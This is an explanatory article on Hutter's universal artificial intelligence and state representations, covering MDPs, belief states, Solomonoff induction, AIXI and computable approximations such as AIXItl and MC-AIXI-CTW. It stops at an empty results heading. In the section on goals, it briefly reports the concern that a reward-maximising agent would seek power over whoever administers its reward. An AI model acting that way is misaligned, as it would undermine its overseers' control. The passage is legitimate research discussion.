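# Hutter's universal artificial intelligence and the problem of building state representations from data

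## What are a history, a state and a state representation?

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and act when it begins with almost no knowledge of its surroundings. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter set it out in a 2005 book of that name. Its central agent, AIXI, maximises expected reward under a weighted mixture of all computable environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter has since pursued a more modest programme, feature reinforcement learning, in which an agent reduces its past to a small set of states and learns what to do in each. The difficulty is in choosing the states, which a human designer does in most applications. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) called this an art that takes designers a lot of effort and proposed to automate it.

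Both lines of work belong to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that improve their behaviour by trial and reward. Both start with an agent that exchanges signals with an environment.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

Time runs in cycles. In cycle t the agent receives an observation oₜ (a camera image, say) and a reward rₜ, which is a number, and then picks an action aₜ. The environment returns the next observation and reward, and the next cycle begins. The history is the full record up to the moment of choice:

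hₜ = o₁r₁a₁ o₂r₂a₂ … oₜ₋₁rₜ₋₁aₜ₋₁ oₜrₜ

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) defines an environment as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward for every history and action, written P(oₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ | hₜaₜ). These probabilities can depend on events arbitrarily far back in the history. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (Majeed and Hutter, 2021) gives the example of a chess player who earns different rewards for two winning positions because of the strategy that led to them.

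The definition of an environment covers only what passes between it and the agent. Van Roy (2024) points out in the lecture notes *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning* that two different programs can implement the same arcade game, and that the difference doesn't matter to the player if the probabilities are the same. Conversely, replacing a robot's colour camera with a monochrome one changes the environment in this sense, even though the room stays the same.

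A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, or a probability for each action. To compare policies one needs a measure of long-run success, and the usual one is the discounted sum of future rewards,

rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), so with γ = 0.99 the agent in effect looks about a hundred steps ahead. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, offer another reading of the same sum: it is the total reward to expect if the run has a chance of 1−γ of ending at each step.

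The value V of a history under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that point on. The Q-value of a history and an action a is the expected discounted sum if the agent takes a now and follows the policy afterwards. Below, V and Q refer to the best possible policy unless another is named. An agent with the correct Q-values needs no further planning, since the best action is the one with the highest Q-value.

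### Markov decision processes and learning by counting

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, with square 3 as the goal. The agent can move east or west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. If the agent runs into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is.

Suppose for now that the agent can read the number of its square. Going east from square 2 then leads to square 3 with probability 0.9 and to square 1 with probability 0.1, however the agent reached square 2. This illustrates the Markov property, which means that the current state and action give all the information in the history about the next state and reward. An environment whose states are visible and Markov is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states, the actions and the probabilities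 p(s′, r′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ with reward r′ after taking action a in state s.

Q-values in an MDP satisfy the Bellman equation. In words, the Q-value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads, assuming the best choice there. In symbols:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r′ | s, a) · [ r′ + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over all next states and rewards, and the maximum over the next action a′. If the only reward in the corridor is 1 for each arrival at the goal, then Q(2, east) = 0.9 × (1 + γV(3)) + 0.1 × γV(1), where V(s) is the highest Q-value in square s. Four squares and two actions give eight such equations in eight unknowns. Value iteration, a standard way to solve them, starts with every value at zero and repeatedly recomputes the left-hand sides from the right-hand sides until the values stop changing.

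Everything so far assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. If it doesn't, it can estimate them by counting. To estimate the probability that going east from square 2 leads to square 3, it divides the number of times this happened by the number of times it went east from square 2. After 183 successes in 200 attempts, the estimate is 0.915, which is already close to the true value. A few thousand steps are enough to collect hundreds of attempts for each of the eight combinations of square and action.

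This holds only if the agent keeps trying both actions in every state. Hutter gives the example of a doctor whose first patient recovers on treatment A and whose second dies on treatment B. If the doctor always picks the treatment that looks better so far, he never tries B again, even though its failure may have been bad luck.

Counting fails on raw histories because each history is longer than the one before, so an agent never meets the same one twice. The count for "this history, followed by this action" is therefore 0 or 1, and the resulting estimate assigns probability 1 to whatever happened, in a situation that will not recur. Waiting does not help either. With only two possible observations, two rewards and two actions, there are 536,870,912 different histories of ten cycles.

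The Bellman equation still holds with histories in place of states, but it can no longer be used as a closed system, because the value of each history depends on the values of longer histories, which depend on those of still longer ones. Hutter therefore calls the history version only pseudo-recursive.

Histories are trivially Markov, because a complete history contains all the information about the future that the past can provide. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Majeed, 2021), describes the process over histories as an MDP with countably many states, none of which ever recurs. A learner needs states that repeat, and it can get them only by discarding some of the information in the history.

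### A state representation is a way of grouping histories

A state representation, or feature map, is a function φ that assigns a state sₜ = φ(hₜ) to every history hₜ. The set of states is normally finite and, if possible, small. Majeed and Hutter give the example of a household robot that has checked every kitchen cabinet since the morning. Its history is hours of camera images, and its state is a shopping list.

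A state representation φ can also be described as a partition of the set of histories. If we group the histories to which φ gives the same state, every history belongs to exactly one group, because φ gives each history exactly one state. Conversely, any partition into groups B₁ to Bₘ defines a state representation that returns i for every history in Bᵢ. If the partition came from φ, this representation equals φ up to the names of the states, which are arbitrary. Choosing φ means deciding which differences between histories to ignore, which is why researchers also use the term state aggregation.

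Whether the states are Markov depends on φ and the environment together. For a history h and action a, add up the probabilities of all next observations that would lead φ to the state s′, and call the result, for each reward r′, P_φ(s′, r′ | h, a). Then φ is Markov if any two histories in the same group have the same such probabilities:

if φ(h) = φ(g), then P_φ(s′, r′ | h, a) = P_φ(s′, r′ | g, a) for all s′, r′ and a.

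The condition concerns the next state and reward, not the next observation. An agent that drives by camera can therefore have a Markov state without being able to predict a single pixel of the next image. The condition must include the reward. Without it, a useless map that puts every history into one state would pass in every environment, because the next state would always be perfectly predictable.

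At the opposite extreme, φ(h) = h keeps everything and always passes, but it brings back the problem of histories that never repeat. Useful maps keep some of the information in the history, and which information they should keep depends on the task. Hutter observes that small nuances in an image are irrelevant to someone driving a car but may help someone buying a painting tell an original from a copy.

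A state can also be useful without being Markov. Van Roy describes a service station that can serve customers in a slow mode for free or in a fast mode for 50 cents per time step. Each arriving customer pays a dollar. Arrival rates may depend on the whole past, because long waits hurt the station's reputation. An agent could still use the queue length as its state and choose the mode based only on that. Van Roy expects such an agent to do well, though perhaps not optimally. The agent can also update the queue length from its previous value and the latest arrivals and departures, without going back over the whole history.

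### Four examples, and the case of hidden states

Hutter gives four examples of summaries that suffice, and they forget the past in quite different ways.

In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the current position is enough to serve as the state, so φ(hₜ) = oₜ. (Strictly, the rules on castling and repeated positions require a few more facts about earlier moves.) If the opponent learns from the game, the current position is no longer enough, because earlier moves also affect the opponent's replies.

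A single snapshot of a moving object that obeys classical physics is not a sufficient state because it does not show the object's velocity. The velocity can be computed from two successive positions, so the state is φ(hₜ) = oₜ₋₁oₜ.

In a clinical trial the order of the patients carries no information, so the agent can replace its history with the number of recoveries and failures under each treatment. Van Roy's example of tossing coins of unknown bias shows why these counts are enough. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability that the next toss of a coin lands heads is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), which depends only on that coin's counts. But the total count grows with each patient, so this state never recurs either. To obtain a finite set of states, the agent has to round, for instance by keeping the proportions to a certain precision.

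The last example is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the environment has Markov states but the agent cannot see them. The agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on the hidden state and the action. The corridor becomes a POMDP if the numbers on the squares disappear and the agent sees only whether it is at the goal. Squares 1, 2 and 4 then look identical.

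The agent's best summary of its past in such a process is its belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history. Kaelbling and colleagues calculate it for the corridor. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4, so its belief vector is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). After it moves east, but before it observes anything, the probabilities of the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It then doesn't see the goal, which rules out square 3, and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1 gives (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, the belief vector becomes (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent is now probably on square 4. If so, it has been there from the start, pushing against the end of the corridor, because it would have seen the goal on the way if it had come from the west. The agent makes each update using Bayes'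 rule. The new probability of a hidden state s′ is proportional to the probability of the observation in s′, times the total probability of arriving in s′ from all the states the agent might have been in.

An agent that kept only the most likely square would have a simpler state but no record of how unsure it was. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a lost robot may do best to read a map or look for a landmark, and it can weigh such an action only if its state includes its uncertainty.

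The belief vector is a function of the history, so it is a state representation, and it is Markov. Any POMDP therefore becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. This conversion has two drawbacks. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) notes that the space of beliefs is continuous even when there are few hidden states, so Hutter suggests a discretised version of the vector. The second drawback, which matters more to a learner, is that computing a belief requires the list of hidden states, the probabilities of moving between them and the probabilities of each observation. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model from the outset, but an agent that knows only its own history has no such model and cannot apply the belief update.

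### Acting without a representation, choosing one, and building one

An agent can work without φ, as AIXI does. Its policy then depends on the complete history, and it has to predict what comes next without counting visits to states.

If the agent does use states, it may be given a list Φ of candidate maps to choose from. Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2013), in *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, study this task for a finite list that contains at least one Markov map, when the agent isn't told which. Such a list can arise when a designer has software that extracts features from video, such as whether a person is present, but doesn't know which combination of features matters. Or the designer may know that the last K observations are enough and suspect that far fewer would do. Or the observations may be continuous, with several possible grids for dividing them into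 cells. The agent has to find out which candidate serves it best while it is acting, in a single stream of experience with no restarts.

Building φ from raw observations is a different task because no candidate maps are given. Even in the tiny setting above, with two observations, two rewards and two actions, there are 2 to the power 536,870,912 ways to sort the histories of ten cycles into two labelled states. Hutter scores maps with a measure based on code length, the number of bits needed to write down the data under a given model. This makes the search a well-defined optimisation problem, but an algorithm must still propose the maps, and Hutter calls inventing such algorithms the most challenging part. Maillard and colleagues mention building a representation as another approach but don't pursue it. Majeed and Hutter ask how well an agent can plan once it has a map, and also treat learning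 the map from data as a separate problem.

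## How does Hutter's universal agent learn without being given states?

AIXI considers every program that could have produced its history, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and averages what they would output next. Unlike a learner that relies on counting, it doesn't need situations to recur. Ray Solomonoff worked out this kind of prediction in 1964 for a passive observer, and Hutter extended it to an agent that acts. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) teach the whole theory at undergraduate level in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

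### Solomonoff's prior and Kolmogorov complexity

Take a universal machine U, which is a computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin tosses as if they were a program. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program p is 2^−ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Solomonoff's prior M gives each sequence x the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

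M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

The sum includes every program p whose output begins with x, except those that merely add bits to another program in the sum, so that no run of tosses counts twice. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The predicted probability that a 1 comes after x is M(x1) divided by M(x).

The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. Sequences with a simple rule behind them therefore get most of the prior, but every program that fits the data keeps some weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025)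 connects Occam's razor with the preference for short programs, and Epicurus with keeping every program that fits the data.

K depends on the choice of universal machine. A program for one universal machine will run on another if it is preceded by an interpreter, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the sequence.

For an agent it is often easier to sum over environments than over programs. The universal mixture is

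ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν, with w(ν) = 2^−K(ν)

where ν stands for an environment and K(ν) for the length of its shortest description. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give both definitions, which are equivalent but need not produce exactly the same numbers.

### How a mixture learns

For example, a mixture might contain three environments that produce a 1 with fixed probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a 0 otherwise. Their starting weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the mixture's probability for a 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.6. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave the observation, and divides by the mixture's probability for it. If a 1 arrives, the first environment's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75.

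| Environment's probability of a 1 | Starting weight | Weight after a 1 | Weight after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.313 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.563 |
| Mixture's next prediction of a 1 | 0.6 | 0.783 | 0.325 |

After ten 1s in a row, the weight of the first environment is above 0.998. The calculation doesn't count visits to a situation. It works just as well if the probabilities depend on the entire past, because every environment in the mixture supplies a probability even for a history that has never occurred.

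How fast the mixture learns depends on the true environment's initial weight w. The mixture is a weighted sum that includes the true environment, so it gives any sequence at least w times its true probability. The logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's is therefore at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one term for each step, and each term is at least the expected squared error of the prediction at that step. So the total expected squared error is at most ln(1/w), even over an unlimited future.

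For an environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, w is 2^−1000 and the bound is about 693. The mixture therefore gets some probability wrong by more than 0.1 on at most 69,300 steps on average. After the last of these steps, its probabilities stay within 0.1 of the true ones.

If the sequence contains no randomness, an even simpler argument applies. Suppose the predictor always chooses the bit backed by more of the remaining weight. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of that weight, while the true program, which is K bits long, keeps its weight of 2^−K, so the predictor can make at most K mistakes.

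Meulemans and colleagues stress that these results require only that the environment be in the mixture. The environment may keep changing, may contain other learners, and need not have Markov states.

### The AIXI equation

An environment program q reads the agent's actions one at a time and outputs an observation and a reward, together called a percept. Let the agent live for m cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. After the history hₜ, the agent takes the action

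aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ₊₁ + … + rₘ) · W

The maximisations run over the actions aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₘ₋₁, and the sum after each one runs over the percepts that might follow. W is the total weight, Σ 2^−ℓ(q), of all programs q that output o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₘ₋₁.

All the learning happens in W. Only programs that reproduce the percepts up to time t contribute to it, so programs drop out as the history grows, and those that remain determine which futures have weight. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. For example, a program can list a series of coin tosses in its code, and its weight halves with each toss listed. The formula omits division by the probability of the history, which would be the same for every action and so would not change the choice.

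The rest of the formula is planning. Suppose that two programs remain, with equal weight. In one, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on, and the right door to a reward of 0. In the other, the doors are reversed. The agent can also spend one cycle, without reward, reading a sign that shows which door is which. If n cycles remain, choosing a door at once earns n/2 on average, and reading the sign first earns n − 1. With ten cycles left, these values are 5 and 9.

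The figure of 9 depends on alternating the maximum and the sum. The maximum over doors comes after the sum over what the sign might show, so the agent can choose a door based on what it reads. If it had to fix both actions beforehand, reading the sign would be worth only 4.5.

AIXI's choice also depends on the horizon m. With one cycle left, a guess is worth 0.5 and the sign is worth nothing. AIXI has no separate bonus for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI explores when the information is likely to raise later rewards, and stops when it is certain enough.

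Other versions replace the fixed lifetime with discounting, which also requires choosing how much the distant future counts. These versions define AIXI as the agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value in the universal mixture ξ.

### Where the states are

Hutter (2003) says in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI's state space is the space of complete histories, so the agent forgets nothing.

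The candidate programs contain something like ordinary states, stored on each program's work tape, which is its private memory. One program that simulates the corridor of four squares might store the number of the current square, while another might store the distance to the eastern end. If the two programs always give the same predictions, no history can eliminate only one of them, and AIXI never has to decide which describes the corridor correctly. Hutter remarks that any ontology is implicit in the programs.

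The programs' weights and the contents of their memories together work like the belief state of a POMDP. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the environments this theory covers are equivalent to POMDPs with infinitely many hidden states. AIXI doesn't need a designer to list the hidden states, because its mixture already includes every computable candidate.

This summary has no bound on its size, and no two histories produce the same one. For any two different histories of equal length, some program could have produced one but not the other, so the weights after them differ. AIXI's belief therefore never returns to an earlier value the way an agent returns to square 2. AIXI can generalise because a short program that fitted the past also makes predictions about histories nobody has seen. It avoids the problem of choosing φ, but requires an infinite amount of computation.

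### Goals without states

A designer who has states can reward the agent for being in a particular one, such as square 3. AIXI isn't given states, and although some of its programs have a variable that represents being in square 3, others predict equally well without one. Its goals must therefore be defined in terms of the agent's exchanges with the environment, using either a reward signal or the whole history.

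Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum of rewards with a more general utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history. They do this partly because they worry that an agent built to maximise an external reward would seek power over whoever administers that reward.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent gets 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at time t, and nothing if it never does. It should press eventually, but waiting one more cycle is always better, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough opening stretch of a history must determine its utility to any desired accuracy. They prove that an optimal policy then exists.

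Another difficulty is that some programs run forever without printing another percept. No algorithm can exclude all of them, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. The missing probability could be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies or as ignorance.

Whether the missing probability is treated as death or only as the end of the prediction can change which action the agent prefers. In an example from the same paper, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 has an even chance each time of paying 2 or ending the interaction. The reward in cycle t has weight 2^−t. If the ending is death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better. If the ending only means that the prediction stops, and the agent cautiously assumes the lowest reward on offer, which is 1, from then on, always taking action 2 is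 worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

### What AIXI cannot do

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the average is taken over all computable environments using AIXI's own weights. Genewein and colleagues say AIXI is optimal in precisely this sense, but does not do best in every individual environment. The optimality guarantee follows almost directly from AIXI's definition, and attempts to prove something stronger have mostly failed.

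AIXI is incomputable because finding W requires knowing which programs will ever print the required output, and no algorithm can decide that in general. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that some algorithm could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, without ever indicating that it had finished. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although an agent within a small margin ε of the optimum is.

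Hutter also constructed a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Its computation time grows as t · 2^l, and when l is 1,000 bits, 2^l has 302 digits. Programmers have had more success using Monte Carlo sampling and considering a much smaller class of environments.

The choice of universal machine raises a deeper problem. For prediction, an unlucky choice costs a fixed number of extra errors. Leike and Hutter proved that for an agent the damage can be permanent. They take any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν pays a reward of 0 forever. For any small ε, the combination

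ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is again a universal mixture. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. The share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a deviation is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). If following π promises more than ε, AIXI follows π.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It can make AIXI copy a policy that predicts every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong, which is worse than guessing at random. They also construct a prior that makes all actions look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime.

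Leike and Hutter accept that these machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but then we would need a way to choose a natural reference machine. The requirement also excludes little. With ε = 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of just ten bits to run programs written for the ordinary one.

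Leike and Hutter also showed that Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy has this property, because for any policy some computable environment rewards exactly its choices and punishes all others.

AIXI is not strongly asymptotically optimal, which would require the gap between its value and the best possible value to go to zero in every environment of the class. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that, for any ε below 1/4, no deterministic policy ends up within ε of the optimum in every computable environment.

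AIXI may not explore enough. It learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it never tries. An action that was worthless for a million cycles may become excellent afterwards, and an agent that has stopped trying it won't find out. However, if the mixture contains only MDPs in which the agent can recover from any mistake, and the agent looks further and further ahead, the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best one.

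With extra exploration, the agent can achieve a weaker guarantee, in which the gap shrinks to zero only on average over time. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good aim, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where the best policy is simple and the rewards are low, and because the required exploration includes actions that the agent expects to be dangerous.

### Predicting oneself, or only the return

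Newer universal agents drop parts of AIXI. Self-AIXI, proposed by Elliot Catt and colleagues in 2023, keeps the mixture ξ over environments but replaces the long alternation of maxima and sums with a second mixture, ζ, over policies. ζ predicts the agent's future actions from its past ones. The agent calculates each action's Q-value by assuming it will afterwards act as ζ predicts, then takes the action with the highest value, much as a chess player might judge a move by imagining how they would probably play on from there. Each choice is a small improvement on the predicted policy, and Meulemans and colleagues explain that ζ can learn to predict these improvements too.

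*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in much the same way, without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

The argument works only if the policies in ζ include the one that Self-AIXI actually follows, which itself depends on ζ. Researchers call this requirement a grain of truth. Catt and colleagues did not show that their mixture meets it. Later work met the requirement by using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about the outputs of machines that may consult the same device. Kim and Lee then removed some other unjustified assumptions from the optimality proof by having the agent occasionally act at random.

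Kim and Lee also drop the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts only its return. This is the discounted sum of the next H rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. AIQI applies Bayes' rule to a mixture of return-predictors, each of which gives a probability for every possible return after a history and an action. It picks a random action with small probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected return.

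Returns are awkward to learn from because each becomes known only after H cycles. AIQI therefore writes returns into its history only at every N-th cycle, with N at least H, and keeps N separate mixtures, one for each position in the period. If H and N are both 3, the prediction in cycle 10 draws on the returns of cycles 1, 4 and 7. The return of cycle 7 covers the rewards for the actions of cycles 7, 8 and 9, which have all arrived by cycle 10.

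An agent without an environment model still takes complete histories as input, with some returns added, so it is no closer to having the kind of state that feature reinforcement learning is designed to find.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best possible value if its return-predictors contain a grain of truth. Its random actions also keep its predictions accurate for short departures from its usual behaviour. If its value remained well below the optimum, some action on the optimal path would have a clearly higher Q-value than the one AIQI takes. AIQI would identify that action from its accurate predictions and switch to it. The 2011 theorem does not rule out this result, because it concerns deterministic policies.

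The guarantee sets no time limit, and its constants are large. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires returns over 917 cycles, rounded to steps of 1/10,000, and 1,307 separate mixtures, each receiving one new return every 1,307 cycles. The agent acts at random at most once in 10,000 cycles. The guarantee also compares AIQI only with the best that is still possible from its current history. If a random action traps the agent where no policy could escape, the resulting loss doesn't count against it.

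AIQI also has a weakness that AIXI lacks. When AIQI learns from a history produced by another policy, its predictions converge to that policy's returns. It therefore prefers actions that turned out well for that policy, which may have failed to take advantage of the best opportunities. Kim and Lee construct a case in which some policy learns to act optimally from such a history but AIQI never comes close. AIXI would succeed there because its weights concern the environment, and Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy can become optimal from a given kind of history, AIXI does too.

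## What does a computable version of AIXI use in place of states?

AIXI weighs every program that fits its history and searches every possible future. A computable agent has to limit both. Hutter's AIXItl keeps the complete history but limits the programs. A later agent runs on an ordinary workstation but predicts from a fixed number of recent symbols.

### AIXItl

AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, searches through policies. Each candidate policy is a program that reads the history and prints an action and a rating, which is meant to estimate the future reward from following that program. AIXItl searches through policies because the more obvious approach, giving each environment program a time limit, works for predicting sequences but fails for an agent, according to Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*.

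If ratings went unchecked, a program that always printed enormous ones would determine every action. AIXItl therefore admits a program only if there is a proof that its rating never exceeds its true expected reward under the universal mixture ξ. Before the first cycle, AIXItl generates every string of length P, checks which are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the programs of at most l bits that those proofs cover. In each cycle it runs each remaining program for up to t steps and takes the action with the highest rating. A program that doesn't finish in time gets a rating of minus infinity.

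No program within the limits that has a short enough proof gets a higher rating than the winner. As the three limits grow, AIXItl's behaviour converges to AIXI's. AIXItl needs no state representation, because each program resumes where it stopped in the previous cycle and can store any information in its own memory.

The preparation takes time of order P² · 2^P. Each cycle then takes time t · 2^l, which is prohibitive even for programs of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters. A computer that ran a billion of these programs per second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action. AIXItl is therefore a theoretical device for showing that a computable agent can match every agent of a given size and speed that provably never overestimates its own expected reward, though with an enormous constant factor in its running time. Hutter expected it to be very difficult to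 remove this factor without giving up universality.

### Trees of recent bits

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gives up universality by replacing AIXI's mixture over all computable environments with a mixture over context trees. The agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, encodes actions, observations and rewards as bits and predicts each new percept one bit at a time.

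A context tree assigns a state to a history by reading it backwards. Starting at the root, the agent takes one branch if the last bit was 1 and the other if it was 0, then does the same for the bit before, until it reaches a leaf. The leaves are the states, and every such tree is a state representation φ. In an example from the paper, the tree stops if the last bit is 1 and goes back one more bit if it is 0, which gives three leaves, for histories ending in 1, 10 and 00. The history 1110 belongs to the second leaf, where the next bit is 1 with probability 0.3.

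The agent has to learn the probabilities at the leaves, and it does so by counting. If a leaf has seen a zeros and b ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is a 1 is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

At a new leaf, the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator gives a probability of ½ that the next bit is 1. After a single 0, it gives ¼. Multiplying its successive predictions gives the probability of a whole sequence, so a 0 followed by a 1 has probability ½ × ¼ = ⅛.

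The agent doesn't know which tree is right, so it averages over all trees up to a fixed depth D. Their number grows doubly exponentially with D, which rules out listing them. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, computes the exact average anyway. It stores one full tree of depth D with an estimator at every node, including the inner ones. At the deepest nodes, the weighted probability W is simply the estimator's probability E for the bits that node has seen. At every other node,

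W(node) = ½ E(node) + ½ W(left child) × W(right child)

The first half covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second half covers those that split it. Multiplying out the formula from the bottom of the tree to the root produces one term for every possible tree. Each decision to stop or split contributes a factor of ½, so large trees start with less weight, much as long programs do in AIXI. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) describes the recursion as averaging over tree shapes in linear time, where enumerating them directly would take too much computation.

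### A history of four bits

Veness and colleagues use the history 1001 and a tree of depth two to show how the agent records bits at the nodes. The first two bits, 10, serve only as context. The third bit, 0, arrives after 10, so the agent records it at the root, at the node for "last bit 0" and at the leaf for "last two bits 10". The fourth bit, 1, arrives after 00, so the agent records it at the root, at "last bit 0" again and at the leaf for "last two bits 00". The two formulas then give the probabilities.

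| Node | Bits recorded | E | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two bits 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Last two bits 00 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Last bit 0 | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| Last bit 1 (and both leaves below it) | none | 1 | 1 |
| Root | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 5/32 |

The root's value, 5/32, is the probability the mixture assigns to the two recorded bits. The root's value was 1/2 after the first bit, so the mixture had given the second bit, a 1, a probability of 5/32 divided by 1/2, or 5/16.

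At depth two there are only five trees, so the result can be checked by hand. The tree with a single leaf starts with a weight of 1/2, and the other four start with 1/8 each. The two trees that separate 10 from 00 give the recorded bits a probability of 1/4, and the other three give them 1/8. The weighted sum is again 5/32. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each tree that separates 10 from 00 rises from 1/8 to 1/5, while the weight of the single leaf falls from 1/2 to 2/5. The agent has begun to favour a finer representation because 10 and 00 were followed by different bits.

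A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf. With a depth of 96, the agent updates 97 nodes, however long its history is.

The original algorithm needs two changes before an agent can use it. First, the agent adds the bits of its own actions to the history as context, but doesn't update the estimators with them, because it doesn't need to predict its own actions. Second, it keeps a separate tree for each bit of the percept. Otherwise it could confuse, say, a bit of the reward with a bit of the observation that followed similar symbols.

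Veness and colleagues prove that the mixture's total expected squared error grows only with the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle goes to zero. This holds if the next percept depends only on the last n cycles, the probabilities stay fixed and the trees are deep enough. For AIXI the total stays below a constant. The mixture's bound includes a logarithm because the agent must also estimate the probabilities at the leaves.

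### Sampled look-ahead

AIXI also plans, by alternating maxima over actions and sums over percepts across all possible futures. In one test problem, a 16-cell grid, the agent has four actions and two possible percepts and looks 12 cycles ahead. A full search would cover 8^12 futures, about 69 billion. MC-AIXI-CTW did nearly as well as possible by sampling 500 of them.

It samples them with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that had already proved itself in computer Go. The search tree starts with the current history. In each simulation the agent follows promising actions down the tree and draws the percepts from its context-tree mixture. When it reaches a history that the search hasn't visited before, it adds this to the tree and picks random actions up to the horizon. It then updates the average return of every history and action along the way. Within the tree, it chooses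 the action a that maximises

(average return of a, scaled to between 0 and 1) + C · √( ln T(h) / T(ha) )

where T(h) counts the visits to the history h, T(ha) counts how often the search tried a there, and the constant C sets how much the search explores. An action that the search has neglected gains from the second term and eventually gets another try. With enough simulations the estimates converge to those of the full search.

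The agent updates its context trees with the imagined percepts during a simulation and reverses the updates afterwards. Because the simulated agent learns from these percepts, the search can find that an action is worth taking for the information it provides, as with the sign and the two doors. This works only if the benefit comes within the horizon, which was two to twelve cycles in the experiments. Veness and colleagues therefore also had the agent take random actions, with a probability that declined over time.

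### Results on nine small problems

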